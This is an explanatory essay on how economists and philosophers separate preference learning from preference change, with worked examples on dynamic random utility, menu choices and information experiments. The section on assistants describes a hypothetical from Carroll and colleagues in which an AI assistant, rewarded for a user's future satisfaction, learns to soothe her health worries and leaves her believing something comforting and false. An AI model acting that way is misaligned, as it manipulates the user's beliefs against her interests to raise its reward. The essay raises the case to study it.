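# Interventions that separate preference learning from preference change

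## Two explanations for a changed choice

People's choices change over the years, and sometimes over a few weeks. A reader gives up crime novels for biographies, or a voter switches parties. Economists and philosophers explain such shifts in two main ways. In *preference learning*, the person's underlying tastes stay fixed while their beliefs about the options, or about their own tastes, improve. In *preference change*, the underlying tastes change. Sometimes both explanations predict the same observed choices, which is called *observational equivalence*, and observation alone cannot distinguish them. Intervening may help, for example by giving the person a fact or repeating an earlier offer.

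A preference in this sense is a ranking of one thing above another. Formal work represents a person's tastes with a *reward function* (economists usually call it utility), which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes more. Preference change is a change in those numbers. Gradual change that no new information explains is called *drift*.

### Changes that information explains, and changes it does not

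Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities may drop that preference if they stop believing this, even though they still want healthy teeth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this example for preference changes that come from changes in belief. Its example of a change in basic evaluations is someone who grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better.

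The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the belief-driven kind a compact form in 1977. Write U(X) for how much a person values X before some piece of news A arrives, and U_A(X) for how much they value it afterwards. Then

U_A(X) = U(A and X).

After learning A, the person values X exactly as much as they used to value X and A together. Suppose we ask someone on Monday whether they would still want a beach holiday if a hurricane were coming, and on Tuesday we tell them that one is. If only their beliefs have changed, their choice on Tuesday should match their answer on Monday. If it doesn't, they forecast their choice poorly on Monday, or something other than their beliefs has also changed.

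People can also be ignorant of their own tastes. Someone who has never eaten celeriac may expect to dislike it, then like it at the first bite. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper that builds on a 1996 proposal by Plott, keeps the assumption that underlying preferences are stable and adds that people have to learn them through experience. On this account, people can at first make choices that go against their own preferences, and their choices come to look consistent as they gain experience.

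In standard rational choice theory, the framework behind most of economics, an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes never change. Preferences over the means to those outcomes change only when the agent learns more about where the means lead. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, argue that some cases do not fit this account. In one, a businessman survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. In another, someone with racist preferences bonds with a new neighbour of a different racial background and gives up the racism. They find it unsatisfactory to say that these people simply learned facts from the crash or the friendship, and they call the change that learning does not explain non-informational preference change. The neighbour is perhaps the weaker case, since a friendship does teach a person things about other people.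 The crash is harder to explain as learning, because the businessman presumably already knew that he would die one day.

Their model treats each option as a point with a position on several dimensions. A wine has a colour, a sweetness, a price, an acidity and so on. Only some of these dimensions move a given drinker, and Dietrich and List call them "motivationally salient". If S is the set of salient dimensions, the value of an option x is

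u_S(x) = the sum, over every dimension j in S, of v_j(x_j),

where v_j(x_j) is the value the person sets on x's position on dimension j. Dimensions outside S add nothing. Take two cars, with invented scores: a large SUV has 8 for convenience and 3 for energy efficiency, and a small car has 5 and 7. A driver moved only by convenience prefers the SUV, by 8 to 5. Once efficiency counts too, the small car wins by 12 to 11. The driver knew all along that SUVs burn a lot of petrol, so no new fact has come in. Dimensions can also drop out of S, as when a poor person becomes rich and stops caring about hardship while remembering everything they knew about it.

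The car example comes from real buying habits, but it is weak evidence. Petrol prices rose in the same years, and Dietrich and List only presume that a shift in taste would remain after accounting for the price rise.

To hold both kinds of change in one model, they let the agent rank lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The value of an action is then

the sum, over every outcome x, of p(x) × u(x),

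where p(x) is the probability the agent gives to the outcome and u(x) its utility, which depends on the salient dimensions. News changes p, by way of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. A change in what moves the agent changes u. The choice depends on the total, and the same movement in the total can come from either part.

Whether u ever changes is an old dispute. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. On their account of fashion, people have a stable taste for social distinction, and only the clothes that confer it change. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, accept that a theorist can recast some changes as information by describing the options finely enough, but deny that this works in general. A Bayesian learner must already have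 given some probability to whatever they come to believe, so nothing can completely surprise them. Bayesian learning also only narrows the possibilities, which makes it awkward for describing a person who switches back and forth between two preferences as the setting changes. And a learner with fixed tastes has no reason to guard against their own future preferences, whereas a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of the bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside.

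These are good reasons to doubt that every change is learning, but they do not show that any particular change is something else. Explanations based on preference change have the opposite weakness, because a theorist who can alter tastes at will can explain anything. Dietrich and List answer that the theorist must say in advance which observable circumstances make which considerations matter, so that a wrong prediction counts against the account. They also allow that their own model could be redescribed with stable preferences over options *as the person perceives them*, and they treat which description is better as a question for psychology. Whether a person's tastes changed therefore depends partly on the level at which we describe the person. The cases below are described in terms of preferences over ordinary outcomes, such as a cup of tea.

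### From coffee to tea

A person has one hot drink each morning. At first it is nearly always coffee, and a few months later it is nearly always tea.

In story A the person's tastes are fixed and they are learning what those tastes are. They first estimate that coffee is worth 0.7 to them and tea 0.5. As they sample both, their estimates move to 0.4 for coffee and 0.6 for tea, which were the true values all along. In story B the person's estimates are always correct. Coffee is worth 0.7 to them at the start and tea 0.5, and then their tastes change, so that coffee is worth 0.4 and tea 0.6.

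Suppose that choices follow these values with some randomness, according to the rule

probability of tea = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (tea − coffee))).

The factor 10 sets how closely the choices track the values; a smaller factor would make them more random. At the start, tea minus coffee is −0.2, so the probability of tea is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.12. At the end, the difference is +0.2 and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. Both explanations give these probabilities. If the values change at the same pace in both, the explanations also give the same probability on every morning in between, including 0.5 on the morning when both drinks have a value of 0.55. In that case, no record of choices, however long, would favour one explanation over the other.

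An observer also cannot tell from the record whether the person came to like coffee less or tea more. The rule uses only the difference between the drinks' values, so a person whose value for coffee stayed at 0.7 while their value for tea rose from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave the same record.

The choices are the same in both stories, but the enjoyment would have differed if a waiter had brought tea by mistake on the first morning. The person in story A would have enjoyed it more than the usual coffee (0.6 against 0.4), and the person in story B would have enjoyed it less (0.5 against 0.7). Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice and drop the reference to mental states. On a strict version of that view, the two stories are the same. Against it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that complicated choices, such as a course of higher education,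 depend on what a person believes the choice will bring about as well as on how they value the result.

### Why it matters to an assistant

Suppose a software assistant orders the drinks. If the person is learning, the early coffees are mistakes. Each is worth 0.2 less than the tea would have been, and at the start the person makes that mistake on 88% of mornings. The assistant should help them find out sooner, by suggesting a sample or sharing what it knows about the drinks. If the person's tastes are changing, pushing tea on the first morning would have made them worse off by the same 0.2. The assistant instead has to decide whether to serve the person's earlier taste for coffee or their later taste for tea, and to consider whether it caused the change itself, for instance by always listing tea first.

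With hot drinks, it seems clear that the person should get what they like now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If she has since learned that her illness has nothing to do with her diet, the assistant should probably follow her later request. If she has learned nothing and simply craves the food, this is the situation her earlier instruction was meant for.

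In another version of the case, the assistant was rewarded in training for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content, though she might have been horrified by this when she gave her first instruction. Her tastes may not have changed, and she may just believe something comforting and false. That would be neither preference learning, since her beliefs have become less accurate, nor preference change. Judging whether the assistant helped therefore requires checking whether what it led her to believe is true, as well as what she now wants.

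Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, using models in which an AI can influence the reward function, and find problems with all of them. Some reward the AI for influence the person would not want, and others are so cautious that in many settings the assistant's best option is to do nothing. The models describe the person by a single "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, so a change in it could be learning, a new taste or a passing mood. Distinguishing these would leave fewer hard cases, because when a person has only learned something, the earlier and later selves want the same thing and the later one is better placed to say how to get it. It would not settle whose preferences count when tastes have changed.

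### A first rule, and ways to test it

As a rough rule, a shift in choices suggests learning if it follows new information and drift if it doesn't. The reasoning is that a person whose tastes and beliefs are both unchanged would make the same choices, apart from chance variation.

The rule is a first approximation that evidence may correct, and it can mislead in both directions. In story A the person learns by tasting the drink, so an observer looking for news or advice will see none and may wrongly conclude that the person's tastes drifted. People may also learn by reflection alone. Conversely, news can change tastes directly. A sociable person who gets a letter about the death of someone close may lose all appetite for parties, even though the letter contained nothing about parties. Choices also vary by chance. Even at the start of the coffee story the person takes tea about one morning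 in eight, so two or three teas in a fortnight mean little. The *noise floor* is the rate at which people answer the same question differently when nothing relevant has happened, and a shift has to exceed it before either explanation is needed.

Testing it takes a *probe*, a deliberate question, offer or change of circumstances for which the two explanations predict different results. An *information intervention* gives facts, such as how caffeine affects sleep, to one randomly chosen group but not another, and compares the two groups' later choices. Repeating an earlier choice with nothing new to learn shows how far choices move without information. Assigning an *untried option*, one the person would not have chosen, shows whether first-hand experience changes their later choices. A request for *retrospective endorsement* asks the person later whether their change of preference was for the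 better. An assistant can also vary the options it presents, for example by no longer listing tea first, to see whether the new habit survives. Formal experimental design ranks probes like these by *expected information gain*, the average amount, in bits, by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about which explanation is true. If stories A and B are equally likely at first, a question that settled the matter would provide one bit, and watching the person choose a drink for one more morning would provide none.

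## What theory says choices over time and choices between menus can reveal

In the coffee and tea story, an observer learned nothing by watching one person choose for one more morning. Economic theorists have worked out what an analyst could infer from richer records, namely the linked choices of many people over time and the options people choose to keep open. Some changes in choice rule out a learner with fixed tastes. Ruling out a change of taste is harder, because many real changes of taste lead to choices that a learner could also have made.

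Most of this work uses random utility theory, which assumes that people know what each option is worth to them at that moment and pick the one worth most. The analyst observes only how often people pick each option, not these values, so the choices look random. *Dynamic* random utility covers a series of choices, and a person's values may differ from one period to the next.

### Why the choices have to be linked

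Suppose 60 of 100 people pick tea and 40 pick coffee. Some may be acting on a best guess about a taste that never changes, others on a taste that will be different next year. Both groups pick the drink they value more today. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) therefore point out in *Dynamic Random Utility* that a single round of choices cannot distinguish a fixed but unknown taste from a changing one, however many people take part.

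A second round of choices helps if the analyst knows what each person chose in the first. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democratic in 2016. The first vote may only reveal lasting political tastes, without influencing the second. Frick and colleagues call this correlation history dependence and ask what forms it can take under different assumptions about how tastes change.

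Two of their models matter most here. In "Bayesian evolving utility", tastes may move over time in almost any way, but people correctly anticipate the possible movements and how likely each one is. "Bayesian evolving beliefs" is a special case in which the underlying taste is fixed and the person is finding out what it is. Write ũ for the fixed taste, F_t for everything the person knows at time t, and E for an expected value. The utility the person acts on is then

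u_t = E[ũ | F_t].

This is a formal version of preference learning. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) uses the same restriction in continuous time to separate changes in belief about a fixed taste from real changes in preference.

### A learner's estimates average out

In this model, the person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Tomorrow's estimate is E[ũ | F_{t+1}], and averaging it over everything the person might learn by then gives back today's expectation:

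E[u_{t+1} | F_t] = E[ E[ũ | F_{t+1}] | F_t ] = E[ũ | F_t] = u_t.

Put less formally, someone who expected to think better of tea tomorrow would already have reason to think better of it today.

Suppose a person estimates that tea is worth 0.2 more to them than coffee. Tomorrow, after a better or worse cup, the estimated advantage may be +0.6 or −0.2 with equal chance, because these average +0.2. It cannot be certain to be −0.1, because a person who knew that today would already prefer coffee.

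One person's estimate can still move as it did in story A, from 0.2 in coffee's favour to 0.2 in tea's favour. But if a thousand people all made the same move, they would not be learners of the kind this model describes. Their tastes may have changed, or they may all have started with the same mistake, perhaps because they had heard that tea is bitter. The model excludes shared mistakes by assuming that people's expectations are right on average. So the test checks fixed tastes and accurate expectations together, and a failure does not show which assumption is wrong.

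Some real changes of taste also satisfy the averaging rule. Suppose nobody is learning, and each tea drinker's actual liking for tea rises or falls by 0.4 with equal probability. The advantage of tea again goes from +0.2 to +0.6 or −0.2, so the choices are the same as the learner's. The rule can detect a change that tends in one direction, such as a liking for tea that fades in most people, but not random changes that average out to zero.

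An analyst observes choices rather than estimates, so Frick and colleagues restate the rule in terms of choices between commitments. For example, a customer might place a drinks order for this month and next that nobody can change later, choosing tea in both months, coffee in both, or tea this month and coffee next. A learner never picks the mixed order, because whichever drink they now think is better is also the one they expect, on average, to think is better next month. But someone who values tea 0.2 more than coffee now, and foresees valuing coffee 0.1 more than tea next month, gains 0.1 by choosing the mixed order over tea twice.

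Frick and colleagues prove that people who fit the evolving-utility model are learners if and only if they never choose a mixed order of this kind. The proof requires at least one pair of outcomes that everyone always ranks the same way, such as more money and less. The test would misclassify people who like variety, since they would also choose the mixed order. The model excludes them by assuming that what someone drinks this month doesn't affect what they like next month.

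### Choosing the same thing again

Most data sets contain repeated choices but no advance orders, and the averaging rule has a weaker consequence for them. If the average of tomorrow's possible estimates is +0.2, at least one of them must be above zero. So among people who chose tea when coffee was available, some must choose tea again when they next face the same two drinks. Frick and colleagues call this *consumption inertia*. They prove that, in a two-period setting where today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options, inertia is the only extra restriction that learning places on the evolving-utility model.

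The second choice has to be between two options. Consider a person who does not know whether they like strong or mild coffee. Strong, medium and mild are equally likely to be worth 1, 0.7 and 0 to them or 0, 0.7 and 1. The expected values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, so they order medium. Once they learn their taste, they will never order medium from the full list again, even though their taste has not changed. If the shop then offers only medium and strong, half of such people will order medium, as inertia requires.

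Inertia is easy to satisfy, so it is limited evidence of learning. Suppose 90 of 100 tea drinkers have switched to coffee a month later. That looks like drift, but learning could also explain it. Each person might have started by valuing tea over coffee by +0.2, with a 90% chance of ending at −0.1 and a 10% chance of ending at +2.9, which averages to +0.2. It may seem far-fetched that everyone started with only a small chance of strongly preferring tea, but the choices cannot rule this out, because they show which drink a person prefers and not by how much. The theorem also holds in the other direction, so any drift that leaves a few loyal tea drinkers produces the same two rounds of choices as some learning process.

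Ordinary noise weakens the test further. If people sometimes press the wrong button, any group will include a few repeat choices, and inertia requires only that the share of repeat choices be above zero. A finite sample also can't establish that the share is exactly zero. If none of 100 people repeated their choice, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

*Consumption persistence* is a different pattern, in which people who chose an option last time are at least as likely to choose it now as people who chose something else. In an example from Frick and colleagues, 80% of shoppers first buy brand x and 20% buy brand y. In the next period, 90% of the x buyers buy x again, while 60% of the y buyers switch to x and 40% stay with y. Inertia holds because some people stay with each brand. Persistence also holds because 40% of former y buyers choose y, compared with 10% of former x buyers.

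Persistence indicates tastes that tend to stay near where they were, whether or not anyone is learning. Neither persistence nor inertia implies the other. If every shopper bought x in the second period, persistence would hold because first-period buyers of x and y would be equally likely to buy each brand, but inertia would fail because no y buyer stayed with y. The coffee drinker who gives up the medium roast can violate persistence while learning.

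Frick and colleagues also show that persistence is a demanding condition when tastes jump among a finite list with fixed probabilities. Under some regularity conditions, it holds only if each person keeps their current taste with some fixed probability each period and otherwise draws a new one from the population's overall mix. If that probability were one half, 90% of the x buyers would repeat (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), and so would 60% of the y buyers (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). But 40% of the y buyers repeat in the example, so this process does not fit it, even though persistence holds for the two brands.

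### What kind of record the tests need

Even the general model, which lets tastes change in any way, rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose two shops have identical sets of customers, and both sell ordinary milk and one brand of organic milk. One week, the second shop also stocks another organic brand. If 80% of customers in each shop buy ordinary milk that week, the extra brand has taken no customers from ordinary milk, so the ordinary-milk buyers in the two shops should behave alike the following week.

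In slides that share the paper's title, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki add figures for the remaining 20%. With the third brand on sale, 15% buy the usual organic milk and 5% buy the third brand. The next week, 65% of the first group and 45% of the second switch to the majority brand. Across both groups, 60% switch, the same share as when the third brand was never on sale.

Frick and colleagues note that their rule excludes what psychologists call the "mere exposure effect", in which seeing something makes people like it more. If customers who saw the extra carton and left it on the shelf went on to choose differently from those who never saw it, that would violate the rule and show that the display itself had an effect. It may have changed their tastes or given them information, for instance that organic milk was becoming popular.

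All of these comparisons depend on groups with comparable histories. In another of the paper's examples, parents choose between two elementary schools. School 1 offers three kinds of after-school care and school 2 offers only two of them, yet 30% of parents at school 1 choose the private centre, compared with 20% at school 2. This is probably because different kinds of parents chose the two schools. If the groups were alike, the difference would suggest incoherent preferences, since adding alternatives should not make an option more popular. Where school 1 admits children by lottery, the analyst can compare parents who won a place with those who applied and lost. Both groups made the same first choice, and chance determined which parents had only school 2's two options.

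Frick and colleagues interpret their data as coming from a large population in which each person goes through the sequence once. Their results also apply to one person who goes through it many times, but a learner would have to start each time knowing only what they knew the first time. Someone who has tasted celeriac can't go back to not knowing its taste, so the results are hard to apply for an assistant that has only one user's log.

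The theory also assumes that the analyst knows exact long-run frequencies and can offer people lotteries. Other work has brought the general model closer to ordinary data. *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (2022) gives conditions for any finite set of purchases over time from known budgets, without assuming stable tastes. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (2023) applies a model of this kind and shows that it can account for the choices of a group in which many people do not fit a single fixed utility function. This is evidence against fixed and fully known tastes, but it does not show whether choices shifted because of preference learning or preference change, since the general model covers both.

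### When the choice itself has an effect

In the main model of Frick and colleagues, tastes and information evolve independently of what the person chooses, so learning is passive. But in story A the person learned by drinking tea, and habits also form through consumption. In both cases past consumption affects present choices, an effect Frick and colleagues call *consumption dependence*. The economist James Heckman stressed in 1981 that this differs from history dependence, in which past choices only reveal tastes that already existed.

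The 40% of y buyers who return to y may have liked it all along, or buying it may have accustomed them to it. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) describes marketing research that uses scanner records of purchases to try to measure how much each contributes. In that literature, the effect of past purchases, called "state dependence", includes the cost of switching brands as well as habit, so a large estimate doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's tastes changed.

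People may repeat a choice without having learned or changed their preferences. In a laboratory experiment, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018), in *Deeper Habits*, found that people relied on their past choices even when they could see all the relevant information and faced no switching costs. Models of habit could not explain this, and Khaw and Zorrilla attribute it to people saving mental effort.

Lotteries offer a cleaner test. Suppose several people choose the same gamble between tea and coffee, and chance decides which one each gets. Their choice reveals the same thing about all of them, so if those who got tea later choose tea more often than those who got coffee, then what they drank made a difference. Frick and colleagues use this idea to extend their models by adding what each person consumed to that person's history. The extended models allow for habit formation, where consuming something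 makes a person like it more, and for experimentation, where a person learns from consuming it. *Consumption Dependent Random Utility* (Turansick, 2024) develops a statistical test for a model with consumption dependence.

A difference between the two groups does not show whether the tea drinkers learned something or formed a habit. The averaging rule helps a little to distinguish the two. Before the draw, a learner expects drinking the tea to raise or lower their estimate by amounts that cancel out on average, whereas a habit moves everyone who drank it in the same direction.

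### Learning about the world and learning about oneself

A person may be uncertain about both the options and their own tastes. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the example of an undergraduate who does not know which job she will be able to get or which career she would like. Her beliefs about the job market may keep changing until she graduates, while her uncertainty about her taste may end a year or two earlier.

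Duraj compares two models that give identical predictions for a single period. In "Evolving SEU" (for subjective expected utility), the student's tastes may change, and she foresees how they might. In "Gradual Learning", she has one fixed taste, and her estimates of it obey the averaging rule. Over several periods, choices between commitments distinguish the two models. If a gradual learner prefers one prize to another for this year, with the later years held equal, she must have the same preference when the prize arrives next year. A student who expects her tastes to shift can violate that rule.

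Duraj's framework can also show when someone has finished learning what they like. Beliefs about the world don't affect choices between options whose outcomes don't depend on it. While a person is still learning their taste, those choices vary in ways the analyst cannot predict. Once the learning ends, they become predictable, though choices between options that do depend on the world may keep varying. In Duraj's example, two investors are each learning how much risk they can tolerate, and the analyst compares how soon their choices become predictable among investments that don't depend on market conditions.

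The inference depends on the assumption that the investors are learning their tastes. Their choices could equally settle down because changing tastes have stopped changing for now. Duraj also assumes that people cannot speed up their learning, and suggests adding the search for information next, since a real student would presumably try an internship to learn faster.

His data include what actually happened in the world, so an analyst can check whether people's beliefs about it were accurate. This deals with part of the problem of shared mistakes, but there is no comparable outside record for checking people's beliefs about their own tastes.

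### Keeping options open

People also choose which options they will have later, such as when they buy a flexible or a fixed ticket, or decide whether to keep biscuits in the house. Economists call the set of options a person will later face a *menu*, and treat choices between menus as evidence of what the person expects to happen to their preferences. David Kreps showed in 1979 that someone who prefers a larger menu to every smaller menu drawn from it behaves as if they are uncertain how they will later rank the items.

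The tea drinker whose estimate will be +0.6 or −0.2 is in this position. If coffee counts as zero, a commitment to tea is worth 0.2 on average. With both drinks available, the person takes tea if the estimate is +0.6 and coffee if it is −0.2, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Keeping coffee available is therefore worth 0.1 to them. It is worth the same to the person whose taste changes by coin toss, as long as they are happy to satisfy whatever taste they turn out to have. A wish for flexibility shows that someone expects their ranking might change, but not why.

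We can learn more from *when* people want flexibility. In an example from *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017), a commuter knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber. If she takes the bus today, she will learn nothing, so she does not care about having a choice tomorrow. If she tries Uber, she wants to be able to take it again in case she likes it.

A commuter may even try Uber when she expects to like it less than the bus. Suppose the bus is worth 0.6 to her, and Uber is worth 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6, an average of 0.54. If she will walk to work from tomorrow, she takes the bus today. If she will face the same choice tomorrow, trying Uber today is worth 0.54 plus an average of 0.72 tomorrow, when she will take Uber again if she liked it and the bus if she didn't. The total is 1.26, against 1.20 for taking the bus twice. In Cooke's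 version, she takes the bus in the morning, finds out at work that she will be making the journey for a few more weeks, and takes Uber in the evening. An observer who saw only her choices might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed over the day.

Cooke calls this *experimentation* and shows that such reversals partly reveal what a person is uncertain about. That is useful because few data sets record choices between menus. His account assumes that consumption affects later preferences only by providing information, though he notes that others have modelled wider effects. A commuter who expected to *acquire* a taste for Uber might also take it today and keep it available tomorrow.

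The two commuters differ when tomorrow's journey is fixed in advance. In Cooke's model, the expected value of that journey does not depend on what the person does today, so learning helps only if the person can still choose tomorrow. An acquired taste makes a second Uber ride more valuable even if the person has no choice about taking it. The table gives the two-day total in each case for the learner above and for someone who values a first Uber ride at 0.54 and a second at 0.80.

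| Tomorrow's options | Learner: Uber today | Learner: bus today | Acquired taste: Uber today | Acquired taste: bus today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus or Uber | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Bus only | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Uber only | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.14 |

If both options will be available tomorrow, both commuters take Uber today, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If only Uber will be available tomorrow, the learner takes the bus today and the commuter with the acquired taste takes Uber. The numbers in this example are invented, but the comparison would distinguish learning from an acquired taste, provided people understand their own situation as well as the model assumes.

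### Removing options

The man in the earlier example who stays out of the bar wants fewer options, and so does Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

Choices between menus can separate people whose later choices are the same, as the tea drinker example shows. Suppose again that the advantage of tea will become +0.6 or −0.2, but that the person regards the second outcome as a corruption of their taste and judges the future by today's value of +0.2. If both drinks are available, they expect to choose each half the time, which is worth 0.1 by today's preferences. Committing to tea is worth 0.2, so they would pay up to 0.1 to have coffee removed, while the learner would pay up to 0.1 to keep it. Paying to remove an option is therefore better evidence of a feared change than anything in the record of later choices.

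Paying to remove an option is not conclusive evidence that a person expects their ranking to change. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2001 that someone whose ranking never changes may also do this, because resisting the option is unpleasant. Suppose a person values a salad at 6 and a burger at 2, and the effort of resisting the burger lowers the value of their meal by 3. They value a menu with only salad at 6 and a menu with both at 3, since they would still eat the salad. A person who expects to give in values the menu with both at 2, the same as a menu with only the burger. Both people would pay to remove the burger, but if it stays, the first expects to eat the salad and the second expects to eat the burger. Frick and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment by Toussaert that used choices between menus to distinguish the two types.

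A person with stable tastes may also prefer a smaller menu simply because they expect to make random mistakes and want fewer bad options to pick by accident, as in a 2018 model by the economist Ke that Frick and colleagues discuss.

The analyst's statistical model can also make people appear to want commitment. Many empirical studies add an independent random shock to the value of every action, including picking a menu. Frick and colleagues give the example of a student with two PhD offers who can decide before or after visiting the departments, at no cost either way. A student who values information always waits, but the standard model with shocks predicts that the student decides early more than half the time. An analyst who takes that model's predictions as a guide to normal behaviour could miss real evidence that people want to keep learning.

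### People who do not foresee the change

Menu choices reveal what people expect to choose later. Kreps's inference, Cooke's inference and the bar example all rely on this. Frick and colleagues' *sophistication* axiom requires these expectations to match later choices. Under this axiom, a person values a larger menu more than a smaller one beforehand exactly when they will sometimes choose one of the added options.

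Many people will not meet the condition that they foresee their own change. Suppose that 100 coffee drinkers say they would pay nothing to have tea on the office order form, and three months later 30 of them order tea from it. The mismatch shows that they did not foresee the change, but not what kind of change it was. Some may have discovered by tasting tea that they liked it, which they had never imagined. Others may have drifted towards it because their colleagues were drinking it. Neither group would have paid beforehand to keep tea on the form or to take it off.

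Menu choices work best for changes that people know well, such as a craving they have given in to before, and are of little use for slow changes that nobody notices. Alice could predict her craving for fast food and guard against it, but she did not foresee that her assistant might soothe away her worries about her health. Her earlier instructions therefore contained no sign that she would have objected.

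## Experiments that give people information

Someone who starts drinking tea after reading an article about sleep may have learned something from it, or may have read it because they were already tiring of coffee. An experimenter can rule out the second explanation by randomly choosing who gets the article. If the readers then change their choices more than the non-readers, the article caused the difference. It could have done so by correcting their beliefs or by changing their tastes, so experimenters measure beliefs as well as choices.

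### The steps of the design

*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews how economists run these studies. In most of them, researchers first ask people what they believe, because the same fact can push people in opposite directions. For example, when Cruces and colleagues (2013) told people where their income ranked, some had placed themselves too high and others too low. The average effect across all participants could be almost zero even if every one of them had learned something.

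The experimenter then gives the facts to a random subset. A *passive* control group receives nothing, while an *active* control group receives different true facts. Roth and Wohlfart (2020), for example, gave people different professional forecasts of how likely a recession was. With an active control group, everyone reads and thinks about the subject, so the groups differ only in what they read.

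Next, the experimenter asks about beliefs again. Suppose someone thinks a cup of tea contains 90 mg of caffeine, reads that it contains 50 mg, and then says 70 mg. They have closed half the gap, so their *learning rate* is 0.5. Researchers usually estimate the rate for a whole sample with the equation

change in belief = β0 + β1 × (treated × gap) + β2 × treated + β3 × gap + error.

Here *gap* is the true figure minus the person's starting belief, and *treated* is 1 for people who got the facts and 0 for the others. The learning rate is β1. The β3 term is included because people in the control group may also move towards the truth, for instance by correcting a typing mistake or thinking harder the second time. Under some standard assumptions about Bayesian learners, β1 is the weight a person puts on the new figure, and 1 − β1 is the weight they keep on their starting belief.

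Published rates are well below 1. Haaland and colleagues cite a rate of 0.39 for people who saw a professional forecast of inflation and 0.32 for people who saw one about a recession. Two weeks later, the rate for the recession forecast had fallen to 0.13.

After measuring beliefs, researchers measure choices. Some ask people what they would do, and others record donations, petition signatures, or home sales. A follow-up survey, usually one to eight weeks later, shows whether the effects last. Effects on choices are typically much smaller than effects on beliefs, so the samples have to be large. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

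### How much choices should change

Let y be the log odds that a person chooses tea over coffee, where 0 is an even chance and higher values favour tea. Let m be how many extra minutes of sleep they expect from choosing tea, g their taste for tea apart from its effect on sleep, and b the weight they put on each minute. Then

y_before = g + b × m_before + noise,

y_after = g + b × m_after + noise.

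Subtracting the first line from the second removes the taste g:

y_after − y_before = b × (m_after − m_before) + difference in noise.

Suppose g is −1 and b is 0.05, and the article raises the person's estimate from 10 minutes to 30. Their log odds of choosing tea rise from −0.5 to +0.5, so the chance that they choose it rises from 38% to 62%. The experimenter can calculate the change in log odds, 0.05 × 20 = 1, without knowing how much the person likes tea.

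If the log odds rise by 1.6 instead, the change in beliefs about sleep leaves 0.6 unexplained. A control group shows how much of that 0.6 comes from answering the same questions twice. If some of it remains after subtracting the control group's change, something other than learning about sleep has affected the treated people. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have learned something else from the article, such as that tea is cheaper.

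This calculation requires a value for b, which experimenters usually estimate from the same data by assuming that g is the same before and after. But that is the assumption the experiment is meant to test. Suppose the article also makes people fonder of tea, raising g by 0.02 for every minute of sleep it leads them to expect. The log odds now rise by 1.4. The experimenter estimates b as 0.07, predicts a rise of 0.07 × 20 = 1.4, and finds no remainder. The method can detect a change in taste that is unrelated to the change in belief, but it can't distinguish learning from a change in taste that is proportional to the change in belief.

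The experimenter can relax the assumption by asking, before handing out the article, what the person would choose if they knew that tea gave them 30 more minutes of sleep. This is the comparison that Jeffrey's formula describes, and it measures b while the person still has their original tastes. In the example, the person would answer that they would have a 62% chance of choosing tea, and would then choose it 71% of the time after reading the article. The difference shows the change in taste. But hypothetical questions are hard to answer, and people may read more into them than the experimenter intends. Someone asked to imagine a tea that helps them sleep may also imagine that it tastes of herbs.

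The experimenter can also look at people who already knew the fact. Their belief doesn't change, so the predicted change in choice is zero whatever b is. If their choices still change more than those of similar people in the control group, a change in this belief cannot explain the difference. The experimenter should ask how sure they were, since confirming a belief can make a cautious person more willing to act on it.

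Researchers can also measure some tastes directly. *The Role of Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Discount Rates, and Earnings Expectations* (Patnaik, Venator and colleagues, 2020) combines students' beliefs about future earnings with survey measures of their attitudes to risk and to waiting. Taking such measures before and after giving students information would show whether those tastes had changed.

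### Choosing a college major

A student who picks economics may expect it to pay well, or may enjoy it. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, tried to separate these motives with an online survey of New York University undergraduates in May and June 2010. They analysed answers from 488 students. Each student gave the percentage chance that they would graduate with a major from each of four groups, and the chance that they would not graduate. They also said what they expected to earn at age 30 in each case, and answered questions about their ability, working hours, and marriage prospects.

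Wiswall and Zafar then showed the students actual earnings and employment figures for US workers, including graduates in each field, and asked the questions again. Many students' earlier estimates had been far off. On average, students had overestimated the earnings of women with business or economics degrees by 31%, and of men with those degrees by 17%.

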